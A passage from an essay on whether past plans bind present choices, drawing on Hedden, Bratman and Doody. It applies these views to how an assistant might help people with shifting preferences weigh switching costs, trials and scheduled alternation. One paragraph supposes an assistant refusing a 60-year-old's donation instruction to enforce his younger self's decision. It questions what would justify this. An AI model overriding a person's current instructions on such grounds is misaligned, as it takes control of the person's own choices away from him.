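The philosopher Brian Hedden (2017) denies that a past plan has any authority of its own, because he thinks how a person is at other times has no special role in what rationality requires of her now. *Time-Slice Rationality* defends the same view about beliefs with the example of Frank, a physicist who switches between theories of quantum mechanics several times a day without getting new evidence. Hedden compares him to a conference of physicists who disagree. If they all had the same evidence, they should agree as well, so for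 Hedden, Frank's mistake isn't a special failure to be consistent with himself.

*Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden 2012) applies the idea to action through an example from Parfit. A Russian nobleman of 20 supports the left but knows that by middle age he will support the right. He can sign a contract now giving $50,000 of his future inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. At both ages he would rather keep the money than make two donations that cancel out. But at each age he also prefers to make the donation he then believes in, whatever he does at the other age, so he makes both.

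Hedden argues that people can only be irrational in the decisions open to them at a given moment, and a series of decisions forty years apart is not open to anyone in that way. If the young nobleman can't control what he does at 60, both his decisions may be rational. His younger and older selves are like the suspects in a prisoner's dilemma, who each do better by betraying the other but would both do better if neither did.

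On this view, the nurse's decision to stay on the wards gives her no reason to stay now that she wants to teach, but its effects might. If she has signed a lease near the hospital or promised her manager another year, those facts bear on what she should do. Bratman calls this a snowball effect, in which carrying out the first steps of a plan creates new reasons to continue. An assistant can therefore count the lease and the promise without deciding between Bratman and Hedden, who disagree about whether the plan matters apart from such effects.

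Hedden makes an exception for people who can bind themselves. If the young nobleman knew that he would carry out whatever he decided, he should decide to give to the left now and nothing later. An assistant can sometimes enforce such a decision, for instance by refusing to send a donation when he is 60. That gives the young man an option he wouldn't have alone. But at 60 he may tell the assistant to ignore the earlier instruction. On Hedden's view, he then has no reason to obey his younger self, so the assistant needs some other ground for holding him to the earlier decision.

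Many people will still feel that someone who keeps reversing is making a mistake. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, imagines paying a nickel to swap a banana for an apple and another nickel to swap back. The two trades together seem foolish even if each made sense at the time. Doody attributes this reaction to our wish to tell flattering but believable stories about ourselves. People want to seem like good teammates, and someone with unstable preferences is hard to rely on. Reversing can harm the nurse's work as well as her pride, because employers who think her fickle may stop taking her back. Her assistant should count this damage to her reputation as part of the switching cost, but it shouldn't treat her embarrassment as evidence that she was wrong to move.

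Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons* discusses a student who changes her main subject so often that she will never graduate at this rate. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* calls her Capricious Carrie. Hedden thinks her unsettled choice of subject conflicts with her present wish for a degree. The review objects that her choice is settled on any given day. On Tuesday, she definitely wants to study philosophy, which would get her a degree. The review suggests that she may be indecisive without being irrational.

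Carrie's assistant can help her without settling that dispute. On Tuesday, she wants both to study philosophy and to graduate. If the assistant shows her how often she has changed subject, she has reason to doubt that another change will get her a degree. That reason comes from what she wants that day, so Hedden could accept it.

### Part-time work, trial periods and scheduled alternation

Before choosing between two options, the assistant can look for something in between. For example, the woman whose wishes change on fixed dates gains 1 point for each month she spends where she wants to be and loses 5 points for each move. If she never moves, she averages 0.5 points a month, however long her phases last. If her wishes change every 12 months and she moves each time, she averages 1 − 5/12, or about 0.58. A part-time arrangement that she rates at 0.6 a month in both moods would be better than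 either. If she rates it at 0.4 because she feels only half committed to each place, it would be worse than either.

Working part-time in both jobs could suit the nurse if she misses whichever job she has left. But she may come to want more of whichever job she did less that week. The assistant can't predict which would happen from her earlier swings, because she has never done both jobs at once.

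A trial can answer that question and make a move easier to reverse, for example through unpaid leave from the hospital. But it has to last long enough. A three-month trial would always succeed for the nurse, whichever way she moved, so her assistant should make the trial longer than her previous spells of contentment and ask her again near the end. No trial is possible for an assisted death, and a trial return to a violent partner could put Ruth in danger.

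Alternating is the best plan when a person gains more from switching than she loses, can count on being able to go back, and would not be happier with a mixture. It also helps if she approves of the whole schedule in both moods, because then there is no need to put her wishes in one mood ahead of her wishes in the other. Owen loses more than he gains if he repeatedly goes through withdrawal for the sake of a few months' smoking. Ruth can't count on going back unless Paul agrees.

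A schedule can itself make alternation worthwhile by reducing the burden of each move. If the hospital and a school agree on dates in advance, the nurse doesn't have to resign, apply again or explain herself. Suppose this cuts the burden of a move from 5 to 2. If she moved every three months, she would gain 3 and lose 2 each time, instead of gaining 3 and losing 5. For the woman whose wishes follow the calendar, the same reduction lowers the break-even point from 10 months to 4.

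Planned alternation also avoids Bratman's complaint about shuffling. He accepts that a higher-level plan can persist while smaller plans change, as when someone studying for a law degree switches from criminal law to tort law, but he adds that avoidable changes to the smaller plans still weaken self-governance. If the nurse's plan is to nurse in winter and teach in summer, however, she carries it out by changing jobs. Hedden's objection raises no difficulty either if she still approves of the schedule each time she moves, because she is then acting on what she wants at that time.

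She still has to work out the details, such as how to keep both professional registrations. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (Snedegar 2017) argues against Hedden that at least one requirement of rationality spans time, namely the requirement to fill in the details of one's partial plans. The assistant can do much of this work for her and should start well before the next swing.

The nurse can't change some commitments every time her preference changes. Suppose she can win one training grant for next year, but must choose the field today. Doody's game show example suggests how to choose. A contestant puts a $50 voucher in one of two boxes, each containing a different holiday, and then picks a box to keep. If she might change her mind before picking, she should put the voucher with the holiday she is more likely to want when she picks. Likewise, the nurse should choose the field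 she will probably be working in next year, even if she wants the other one today.

The schedule also affects her colleagues, patients and pupils. A hospital can plan around a nurse who leaves every spring, but losing its teacher every three months may harm a class more than moving helps the teacher.
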